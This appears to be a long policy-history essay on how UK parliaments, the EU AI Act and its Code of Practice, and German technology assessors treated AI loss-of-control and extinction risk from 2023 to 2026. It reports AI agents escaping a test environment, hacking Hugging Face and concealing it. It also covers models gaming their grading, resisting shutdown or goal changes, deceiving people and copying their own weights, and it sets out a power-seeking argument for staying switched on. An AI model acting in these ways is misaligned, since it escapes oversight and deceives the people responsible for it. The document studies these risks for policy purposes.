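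The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was meanwhile studying large language models. Its first witnesses were Ian Hogarth, an investor whom Sunak had put in charge of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute; Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute; the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence; and Ben Brooks of Stability AI. In February 2024 the committee reported that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years, and very probably not within ten (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024). The peers thought the government had become too preoccupied with catastrophe and should focus more on opportunities and on nearer risks, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

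German assessors would have agreed with the advice, but their method was very different. The peers asked how likely extinction was and answered with dates. Assessors who decline to make such estimates can never turn out to be wrong, but they don't tell parliament how worried to be. The three years are nearly over, and the first part of the peers' judgement has held. The second part runs until 2034, and several experts now dispute it.

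### The official assessors

Britain's assessment office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), dates from 1989 and belongs to the same European network as TAB. It usually publishes briefings of a few pages. Its advisers have written about interpretable machine learning (2020) and about AI in health care (2021), education (2024) and mental health care (2025). The last three begin with a field of use, as a Bundestag project group would have. None of the four is about losing control of AI.

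The House of Commons Library, which briefs members separately from POST, published *AI safety*, an introduction by Elizabeth Rough, in October 2026. Rough (2026), who is also on the staff list of the 2016 inquiry, starts with biased training data, cybercrime and engineered viruses. She then turns to the debate about whether a superintelligence is possible, whether anyone could control it and whether it might threaten humanity's existence. She also describes a dispute over method, in which some researchers want to test models before release, while others think that safety depends on where and how people use them, as assessors in Karlsruhe have always thought.

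In Washington, the closure of OTA in 1995 left Congress without an assessment office. In 2002 Congress had its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), try technology assessment, and in 2019 the GAO set up a team for science and technology. The GAO's first large report on AI, in 2018, came out of a meeting of experts on cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. Reports on AI in drug development, patient care and medical diagnosis followed between 2019 and 2022.

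A GAO assessment of generative AI from April 2025 is the closest match to TAB's study of ChatGPT, which Steffen Albrecht wrote for the Bundestag two years earlier. The two have a similar structure. GAO named five risks to people: unsafe systems, poor data privacy, cybersecurity, unintentional bias and a lack of accountability. It also examined how much electricity and water the systems use. Like TAB, it set out several policy options, including changing nothing.

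The GAO's assessors wrote that they could say almost nothing definite about these risks, partly because the technology was changing so quickly and partly because companies kept important technical information private. The Senate witnesses wanted to solve this problem, and a licensing agency of the kind Altman had proposed could have demanded the information. The assessors had learned as much as anyone can by studying uses from the outside, but their brief gave them no reason to ask what else the missing documents might contain.

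### Safety becomes security

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and people who feared extinction worried that the government was dropping their subject. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech and would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The change therefore removed some of the risks on the assessors' list but kept most of those the Senate witnesses had raised. At the end of that year the institute still warned that in the worst case the unintended behaviour of AI systems could lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The American government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that change of name did reflect a change of priorities.

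The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. In the first debate, on 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, citing a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. The opening paragraph of the House of Lords Library's briefing for peers lists privacy, bias, misinformation and cyber risks. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reprints the official record, a speaker in the debate quoted the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and said that reducing this risk should be *the* global priority.

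On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament's record shows how far the peers disagreed, even among those who took the danger seriously. Hunt's best argument was that Britain could set rules before the technology existed, as it had for embryo research. In the 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, when nobody could keep one alive for more than two days. This argument directly counters the German inquiry commission's reason for leaving strong AI aside, which was that it was not near. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because Britain could enforce the 14-day rule in its own laboratories, but a British rule on superintelligence would not bind the companies in California most likely to build it.

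Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible to negotiate while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, considered it unenforceable and preferred an expert commission. He also wanted the government to consult on the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to open their models to the institute, which depended on the companies' goodwill. The Bishop of Hereford saw a moratorium as the only safe way forward. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara wanted the government to confirm that it would not suppress the research at all.

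Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, argued that even a one per cent risk would be unthinkable in aviation. He cited a 2022 survey in which a majority of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey is weaker evidence than this suggests. Fewer than 200 people answered the questions on extinction. The median answer was 10 per cent for extinction through loss of control but 5 per cent for extinction through AI of any kind, and both cannot be right because the second category includes the first. His aviation argument still holds, because it requires only a one per cent risk.

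The government's spokeswoman praised the institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and declined to speculate about legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Less than a week later, Tarassenko again asked for a group of experts on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of an internal test. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to Rough they took steps to conceal what they had done. Russell had wanted a compulsory off switch for two events, one of which was a system breaking into other computers. The agents got round their restrictions, which the argument about extinction requires. The incident does not show that they wanted power, but the argument does not depend on that. In the House of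 Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

The British debate remained unsettled in mid-September 2026. On the 14th the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples are sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline, and face recognition in public. One witness had warned the committee that such everyday issues would be hard to separate from existential risk, but it dealt mostly with the everyday issues. The committee also wanted responsibility to lie with the companies that build the systems, which would suit people worried about extinction too.

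On the 15th, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government called this the wrong approach. On 28 September it told Lord Goldsmith, in a written answer to a question about the dangers of superintelligence, that most AI systems are "regulated at the point of use by our existing regulators". Montgomery had asked the Senate for regulation at the point of use in 2023. That policy is sound for a program that sorts job applications, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so they had no point of use to regulate.

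Governments elsewhere had begun to use stronger language. Several heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that September, and the Future of Life Institute's policy director thought it needed to be backed by immediate action. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked governments to make the companies limit recursive self-improvement, a process Good had described in 1965 in which AI systems build better AI systems.

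The Commons business committee opened its own inquiry on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had to respond the same day. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) cited whistleblowers' warnings about catastrophic risks. Few assessment offices could have arranged such a confrontation. TAB, for example, cannot summon a company and question it in public about a former employee's accusation.

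The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The MPs listed loss of control, misuse and cyberattacks among the risks that might outpace people's ability to manage them. They found ten gaps in British rules, several of which concern the period before a system is released. The state cannot demand access to models, control how companies train them or use them internally, require evidence of safety before release or stop a release. The German inquiry commission examined AI in six fields of use and so could not see the dangers that arise at this stage. The MPs justified their whole programme on economic grounds, arguing that businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust.

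Also in November, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the method of training on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and later worked for the American safety institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that he told the audience he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Christiano's timeline is his own judgement and is hard to reconcile with the Lords' 2024 forecast. Researchers can, however, look for gaming of the grading in existing models.

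On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". According to Self's *Burnham* (2026), he wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and planned to put this at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Nine weeks earlier his government had answered a question about superintelligence by referring to existing regulators.

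Burnham had received a letter the day before from the AI Security Institute (2026), and he had it published. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that proof of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

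## Systemic risk in European law, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission gained the power to demand access to AI models in August 2026, and it can also order a company to take a model off the European market. In November 2026, British MPs complained that their own state could neither demand access nor stop a release. The Commission's powers come from the EU's AI Act, which began in 2021 as a law about the uses of AI, much as a German technology assessor might have designed it. Negotiators settled the rules for the most capable models only at the end of 2023, after the British and American debate about extinction had reached Brussels. The rules on uses and the rules on the most capable models rest on different ideas of where the danger lies.

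### Four classes of use

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, traces its structure to the EU's rules on product safety. Under such rules a manufacturer declares what a lift or a toy is for, checks it against the requirements for that kind of product and then sells it, while authorities watch the market. The Commission sorted AI systems in a similar way, into four classes that resemble the German risk pyramid of 2019:

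1. Banned uses, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour.
2. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, judging who gets a loan or marking exams, and AI that keeps a product like a medical device safe. The provider must assess the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system.
3. Uses that require openness. People must be able to find out that they are talking to a chatbot or watching a deepfake.
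4. Everything else, such as spam filters, with no new duties.

Like the pyramid, the scheme suits only systems with a known purpose. ChatGPT came out nineteen months after the proposal. A week later, the member states agreed their negotiating position, which left the rules for general-purpose systems for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for obligations on the companies that build the underlying models.

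### Von der Leyen reads out the statement

On 13 September 2023, in her annual speech to the European Parliament in Strasbourg, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read out the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI published that May. Six years earlier, the Parliament had removed a reference to the survival of the human species from its resolution on robots.

Von der Leyen said that the window for guiding the technology responsibly was narrowing. She wanted a panel of scientists to advise governments on AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does on the climate, and she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers. She also called the AI Act a blueprint for the world. The Act was an odd remedy for the risk of extinction, because the Commission's proposal dealt with job applications and loans and contained nothing that would reduce that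 risk. Only Parliament's additions applied to the companies that the statement was about.

### Three governments object

Two months later, those additions nearly prevented the law from passing. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for the models themselves. Their main arguments were that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, and that untested rules might hold back European companies. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards", which describe what a model can do and where it fails, with no penalties at first. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to play in the top league of AI.

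The ministers had companies to protect. France had Mistral, a start-up a few months old that a former French digital minister was advising, and Germany had Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. But German assessors had also made the ministers' first argument. They had used it to decide what to study, not to exempt anyone from the law, and nothing indicates that the ministers took it from TAB.

The argument has some merit, since a small developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do. But if a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, every application built on it may have the same problem, and only the developer can fix it in the model itself. The economic argument has held up less well. Three weeks after the member states approved the final text in February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Later that year, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete on the largest models.

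Spain, which chaired the member states' negotiations, brokered a compromise in December 2023. Under it, all developers of general-purpose models have to document them, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The code that the three governments wanted became a way for companies to show that they comply, but the Commission can fine companies that break the underlying rules.

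### How the model rules work

The rules for the most capable models work in six steps:

1. Definition. A systemic risk comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market because the models reach so many users, or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread "at scale across the value chain", according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, meaning from the developer to the companies that build on the model and on to their customers.
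2. Presumption. The Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.
3. Notification. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception.
4. Designation. The Commission can add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can consider how autonomous the model is, for instance, or whether 10,000 European businesses use it.
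5. Duties. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces these duties and the remark that risks may stem from development as well as use. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.
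6. Supervision. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, can request documents, test the model itself, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, and twenty thousand such chips would take six days. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about a thirtieth as many operations. According to Carey, around 25 models had passed the threshold by 2025, all from private companies. President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in 2025, used the same measure with a threshold ten times as high.

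Carey finds the threshold arbitrary. A smaller model could be dangerous in a power grid, a larger one might be harmless, and developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers instead of during training. These points are true, but passing the threshold only starts an examination and does not imply that smaller models are safe. Training compute is also a practical criterion because developers can measure it before anyone uses the model, when the classes of use are no help.

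The Act's recitals give examples of systemic risks, most of them in Recital 110. They include bias and disinformation, which any assessor would expect, as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves, which the Bundestag's inquiry commission had left out in 2020. The wording on control comes verbatim from the Bletchley declaration, and most of the other wording comes from a voluntary code that the G7 governments published two days before the declaration. Germany, France and Italy had approved both texts a few weeks before they objected to binding rules.

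European legislators adopted the language of the summits almost unchanged, but they did not mention extinction. The worst event they listed is a chain reaction that affects an entire city, field of activity or community.

The rules also have a gap, because a company that keeps a model to itself, perhaps to build the next one, can stay outside them. Under the text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Once the model is on the market, the company must also consider how it was developed. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was worried about companies using AI models to build their successors.

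### The Code of Practice

The Act left the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, and more than a thousand companies, researchers and organisations could comment. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against risk, and Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center in Berlin, was one of his deputies. Marietje Schaake chaired the group on how companies govern their own risks. As a member of the European Parliament in 2016, she had wanted to delete the recital on human survival.

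The experts published the code in July 2025, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter lists four systemic risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The possible causes listed include deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the pursuit of power. These causes are close to the third and fifth steps of the argument about extinction, and the Commission accepts the code as a way to comply with EU law.

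Companies that sign have to do roughly the following:

- Write a safety framework that defines levels of danger, mainly by what a model can do, and says what the company will do when a model reaches each level.
- Test the model throughout its development, normally with outside evaluators as well.
- Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold the model back if it is not.
- Send the AI Office a report on the model before releasing it.
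- Report serious incidents quickly. If a model copies its own parameters out of the company's computers, the company has five days.

The legislators defined risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but nobody can give a credible probability for loss of control. The levels of danger avoid this old difficulty. A tester can find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer without help, and the company can agree in advance to stop if the model can do this, however likely anyone thinks loss of control is.

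The weakness is that the company decides what is acceptable. Carey objects that the Act lets the firms that produce systemic risk decide what it covers. In the draft Carey examined, risks to fundamental rights had moved from the list that companies must consider to a list of possible additions, and the final version still leaves companies to work out whether such risks belong. Carey suspects that developers favour risks they can measure. That can't be the whole explanation, since loss of control is harder to measure than discrimination. The Act's separate rules against discrimination in high-risk uses probably also mattered.

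Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect". Companies may rely on the code, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act.

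### What applies in December 2026

The amendments of July 2026, known as the digital omnibus, mostly postponed things. The Commission had been slow to get technical standards written, and many member states had not set up their authorities. Combined with the original timetable, this leaves the law as follows:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on sale |
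| Fines and inspections for those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child abuse | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as job applications and loans | 2 December 2027 (was August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 (was August 2027) |

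The part of the law closest to the assessors' way of thinking is therefore mostly not yet in force, while the part most influenced by the Anglophone debate is. Nobody planned this order, which arose because rules for high-risk uses need standards and inspectors in 27 countries, whereas rules for a few dozen models need one office in Brussels. Until December 2027, though, the argument that the Act already deals with discrimination elsewhere is only partly true. The legislators also extended the AI Office's supervision to many applications that companies build on their own models, and to AI inside the largest online platforms.

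The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, "EU supervision of AI enters the stage of 'real enforcement'"). On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

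By October the Commission's language was close to von der Leyen's in 2023. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, pointed to AI agents that had escaped their environments and deceived people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. President Trump called existential risk from AI a "hoax".

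### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit partly fulfilled von der Leyen's wish for a scientific panel by commissioning the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads it, advised by experts nominated by about thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report gathers evidence on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations, rather like Grunwald's mapmaker. The 2025 edition also addressed loss of control, which the assessors had mostly avoided, and described it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It reported wide agreement that existing systems could not yet cause this, and wide disagreement about the future.

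Privitera, Bengio's deputy on the code, was also the lead writer of the report's first edition. Germany's representative is Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In the DFKI press release *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), Krüger said that other major AI nations were a step ahead and that Germany needed its own AI safety institute to advise the government continuously. He compared the missing protection to an airbag. The press release treated control as a matter of reliability, since people have less control over agents and mistakes therefore matter more. That is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that a system might resist correction, which an airbag would not prevent.

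The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts loss of control as a malfunction, while its systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. In one of its examples, doctors who had worked with AI assistance became less able to find tumours without it, as the German Ethics Council had feared in 2023. Although Bengio helped write both documents, the EU's code classifies loss of control as a systemic risk and treats doctors' loss of skill as at most a candidate for that category.

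### Cascades in the town hall

The term "systemic risk" is older than either document. Economists use it for the danger that a whole financial system breaks down, as nearly happened in 2008, when one bank's losses spread to others. In 2003 the OECD extended it to systems such as health, transport and telecommunications. The German sociologist Ortwin Renn developed this wider meaning, and German assessors use it.

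TAB published the latest example in June 2026 as part of its Resilience Radar. In *Infrastruktursystem Staat und Verwaltung* ("The infrastructure system of state and administration"), Kahlisch, Kehl and colleagues (2026) describe systemic risks as threats that cross borders between regions and sectors, set off cascades and may cause abrupt change at a tipping point. They add that societies often notice and regulate such risks too late. One of their cases began in October 2023, when criminals attacked an IT company that served 72 municipalities in North Rhine-Westphalia. The company shut down most of its systems. Social services offices could not pay benefits, registry offices closed, and nobody could reach the administrations by telephone or email. At least 1.7 million people lived in the towns affected.

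By TAB's definition, that was a systemic risk that had materialised. It was not one under the AI Act, because no AI model was involved. If a chatbot explained to one man how to poison a railway carriage, the Act's rules on systemic risk would apply even without a cascade. The two meanings overlap when many organisations depend on one model. If all 72 municipalities used the same program to check benefit claims and it began to reject valid ones, TAB's assessors would recognise a cascade, and the flaw would have spread along the value chain as the law describes. But a model with modest capabilities could cause this, and the Commission might never have designated it as posing a systemic risk.

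The difference arises because TAB's assessors start with something society cannot do without and ask what could break it, while the AI Office starts with a model and asks what it could do. TAB's approach led its assessors to notice that 96 per cent of administrative staff work with Microsoft products every day, a dependence that no rule about training computation would reveal. The AI Office's approach lets it examine a laboratory's work before any town hall has bought the product. Kahlisch and colleagues do propose closer study of autonomous AI agents in public offices.

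### Catastrophe by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at Edinburgh, offers a way to join the two. Kasirzadeh calls the usual idea of AI catastrophe decisive, meaning that a superintelligence causes a sudden event from which humanity never recovers. She contrasts this with an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms wear down society's ability to cope until some shock brings an irreversible collapse.

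Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2035. Deepfakes make it nearly impossible to tell what is real, criminals break into millions of household devices, governments watch everyone, and people stop trusting institutions. AI-designed financial products unsettle the markets, and rights erode. Then an AI-driven attack knocks out power grids on three continents. Any of the earlier harms could come from a European assessment report, and her vocabulary of feedback loops and tipping points is close to TAB's. In 2011 TAB also worked out how quickly people would die in a long blackout, which could serve as evidence for part of the scenario.

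The hardest step in the argument is from collapse to collapse without recovery. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of its people or more, and Germany recovered from its collapse in 1945. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risks to the build-up of nuclear weapons, but people fear that those weapons will be used in a war, which would be a decisive event. Her own scenario also depends on a single attack. Accumulated harms make such a shock more likely and the damage worse, which is a good reason to reduce them, but it does not follow that they are a separate path to extinction.

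The idea also gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about surveillance and disinformation, but it gives assessors little reason to study whether a model would resist correction. A company could build a model that resists correction even in a country with excellent privacy law, honest media and a robust power grid.

The connection does hold for dependence, because the more a society relies on a system, the harder it is to switch off, whether the system is merely faulty or is working against its operators. During the 2023 attack, the IT company could still shut down its own computers, although this closed offices in 72 towns. If those offices ran on agents from one foreign supplier, officials who noticed a problem might have to choose between letting the agents continue and leaving people without their money.

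## German assessors study loss of control, 2023 to 2026

In the autumn of 2023 Reinhard Heil, an assessor at ITAS in Karlsruhe who had written about nanotechnology and vision assessment, began to study whether an AI system could work against its operators. That November he gave a talk in Heidelberg on whether uncontrollable AI was an existential risk. The research ministry then paid for a project on the subject, which ran in 2024 and 2025. In those two years AI companies and independent testers published detailed reports of models that tried to avoid a shutdown, so part of what had been a philosophical question could be studied by experiment before the assessors had finished.

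### An assessor interviews a novelist

Around the start of the project, Heil interviewed Karl von Wendt for the technology assessment journal *TATuP*. Von Wendt earned a doctorate in AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and writes novels about AI under the name Karl Olsberg. In the interview, which appeared in March 2024, he complained that hardly anyone in Germany took the existential risks of AI seriously, although they were high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain. Heil replied that technology assessors, the German Ethics Council and campaign groups had studied the risks of AI thoroughly, but agreed that they had paid less attention to existential risks.

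Heil then put the usual objections to von Wendt. Yann LeCun regards the danger mainly as wild speculation, and the German columnist Sascha Lobo warns that talk of future dangers suits AI companies because it distracts from present ones. Von Wendt understood why people distrust Elon Musk or Sam Altman, but pointed out that Hinton and Bengio had signed the same warning. He wanted to discuss arguments instead of motives, which is reasonable, since a person's motive for making a claim doesn't make it false.

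Von Wendt began his own argument with the problems of having a house built. Clients have to explain exactly what they want, the builder may want to do as little as possible for the money, and defects may appear only years later. He thought all three problems are worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand a builder and cannot take it to court. In his view, Bostrom's argument about self-preservation applies as soon as a system can make plans that include itself. *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, an essay on the same theme, calls this ability strategic awareness and distinguishes it from consciousness, since a chess program can protect its queen without having feelings.

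Heil asked whether only a general AI could escape control. Von Wendt thought that long-term planning and a superhuman ability to manipulate people or machines might be enough, even if the system lacked everyday skills such as frying an egg. He did not want to stop AI as a whole, and believed that specialised systems could solve nearly all scientific and social problems without this danger. His favourite example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of proteins.

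Heil remarked that technology assessors avoid concrete statements about the more distant future, but asked von Wendt for a date. Von Wendt feared that the critical phase could begin before 2030. He said that GPT-4 and its rivals were not yet agents in his sense, because they did not make and pursue long-term plans. Companies have since made a great deal of progress on building systems that do.

He ended by asking for research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for AI to become uncontrollable, so that governments could draw red lines that no sane person would cross. A year later ITAS tried to commission such research.

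### Conditions instead of scenarios

According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, Heil's team planned to review the literature and then survey experts using the Delphi method, in which the same people answer questions over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new one. Interviews would apply the results to Germany, and outside specialists would contribute expert opinions. ITAS justified the project partly on the grounds that early study of the risks was essential for the successful and socially acceptable use of AI, and so for its economic success. Technology assessment in Germany is often justified this way, but it is an odd reason to study extinction.

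The tender for the outside opinion, ITAS's *Existential risk of AI*, offered up to 70,000 euros for a report due on 30 September 2025. Bidders were told to leave the scenarios aside and examine which conditions would have to hold for them to occur, and how far those conditions already held. They also had to separate verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture, much as Armin Grunwald had graded the ingredients of a vision. The main questions were these:

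1. Which capabilities lead researchers to class AI as an existential risk, and which of them do current systems have?
2. How can anyone demonstrate these capabilities? Is it any use to test them one at a time if the danger lies in the combination?
3. Which outside conditions, such as access to resources or connections to other systems, would have to be met before the capabilities lead to a loss of control?
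4. Is instrumental convergence an assumption, or a conclusion that follows necessarily from the structure of advanced AI? Is there evidence for it?
5. Which technical countermeasures do researchers propose, and would they work?

The third step of the argument about extinction, usually called instrumental convergence, is that very different goals make the same few means useful. That step is a good place to test the argument. The question of how abilities combine is also a good one, because a program that only finds security holes or only makes long plans may be manageable, while a system that does both could find its own way out of a test.

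ITAS did not ask for a probability of catastrophe in its tender. In *Open call*, miller-max (2025) looked for a partner to write a bid and misread the tender as aiming, in a way, to get to such a probability, or "p(doom)".

ITAS made the argument about loss of control slightly easier to dismiss than it should be. In the tender, ITAS describes scenarios in which AI is "potentially misanthropic", but the argument only requires AI to be indifferent to people. ITAS also defines instrumental convergence as a claim about all intelligent agents, which a single exception would refute, whereas Bostrom claimed only that it holds for a wide range of goals and situations.

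A small calculation helps with the fourth question. Suppose a system can bring about 99 outcomes if it keeps running, and switching it off leads to one other. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the 100 outcomes first, there is a 99% chance that staying on serves the goal better. Turner and colleagues proved a similar but more general result for a class of simple decision problems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

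The proof assumes that a system always picks the best route to its goal and that goals are spread evenly over the possibilities. But developers don't choose goals at random, and training might teach a system to accept a shutdown as readily as any other instruction. The proof therefore establishes instrumental convergence only for ideal goal-seekers, and extending it to the systems that companies train is an assumption. Only experiments can show how closely those systems resemble the ideal.

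ITAS has published little that would settle the matter. Its project page lists the interview, the literature review, a paper on the hype around ChatGPT and several talks, the last in Saarbrücken in November 2025. The technical assessment was due by then, but the page lists neither it nor any results of the Delphi survey.

Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) have since published a larger Delphi survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which they questioned 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks by probability and severity, and judged who was most vulnerable and who was responsible. The first finding the team reports in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is that many of the risks could be catastrophic. A survey of expert beliefs cannot replace the examination of conditions that ITAS had ordered.

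### Eighty-one papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil published the literature review in the journal *AI and Ethics* in January 2026. They had searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search produced 233 hits, or 188 without duplicates. They read the abstracts, kept 110 papers for closer study and then dropped another 29, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

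They had three questions. They wanted to know how the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk, how they deal with time and probability, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions they consider. From the answers they developed what they call a heuristic, a set of questions for anyone who reads a text about AI and catastrophe. In shortened form, the results and the questions are:

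| Subject | What the reviewers found | What readers should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Many papers measure AI against people and cite victories in games or on benchmarks | Does the text infer general ability from closed tests? Does it equate people and machines? |
| Speculative assumptions | Many papers bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and few define AGI clearly | Does the subject shift from AI to AGI? What would prove that people had lost control? |
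| Time and probability | Calculations of probabilities and thresholds are very common, and some papers expect a sudden loss of control | Does the text treat the risk as calculable? What tone and imagery does it use? |
| Material and political conditions | Almost no paper discusses them | Does the text deal with ownership, infrastructure and regulation? |
| Who is speaking | Mostly computer scientists and engineers, with Bostrom as a prominent reference | Does the writer have a personal, financial or political interest? |

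Bareis and colleagues give some damaging examples. One paper divides history at the moment when machines become conscious, without showing how that could happen. Another proposes humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs". One writer sets an acceptable level of risk at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers give their users more authority than the evidence supports. They also noticed that a hard test for chatbots, now called Humanity's Last Exam, was first named Humanity's Last Stand.

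A few papers disagree. Thorstad argues that growth in AI will run into shortages and the laws of physics, and that predictions of runaway growth need extraordinary evidence. Leggett suggests that people have already built an uncontrollable machine, the corporate market, whose single goal is a return on capital. The comparison is good, but it also supports taking a machine's goals seriously, since companies can do harm that nobody intended.

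The reviewers conclude that the scenarios are better described as speculative "wishful worries" than as plausible futures that policymakers must put first. They borrow the term for problems that would be nice to have compared with the agonies of the present. But their method could not support this conclusion. They write that nobody can prove or disprove such futures and that one can only assess their plausibility. Yet they mostly assess how the papers argue, and a bad argument for a danger does not make the danger less likely. They also hardly discuss instrumental convergence, although their own institute had given it a separate question in the tender.

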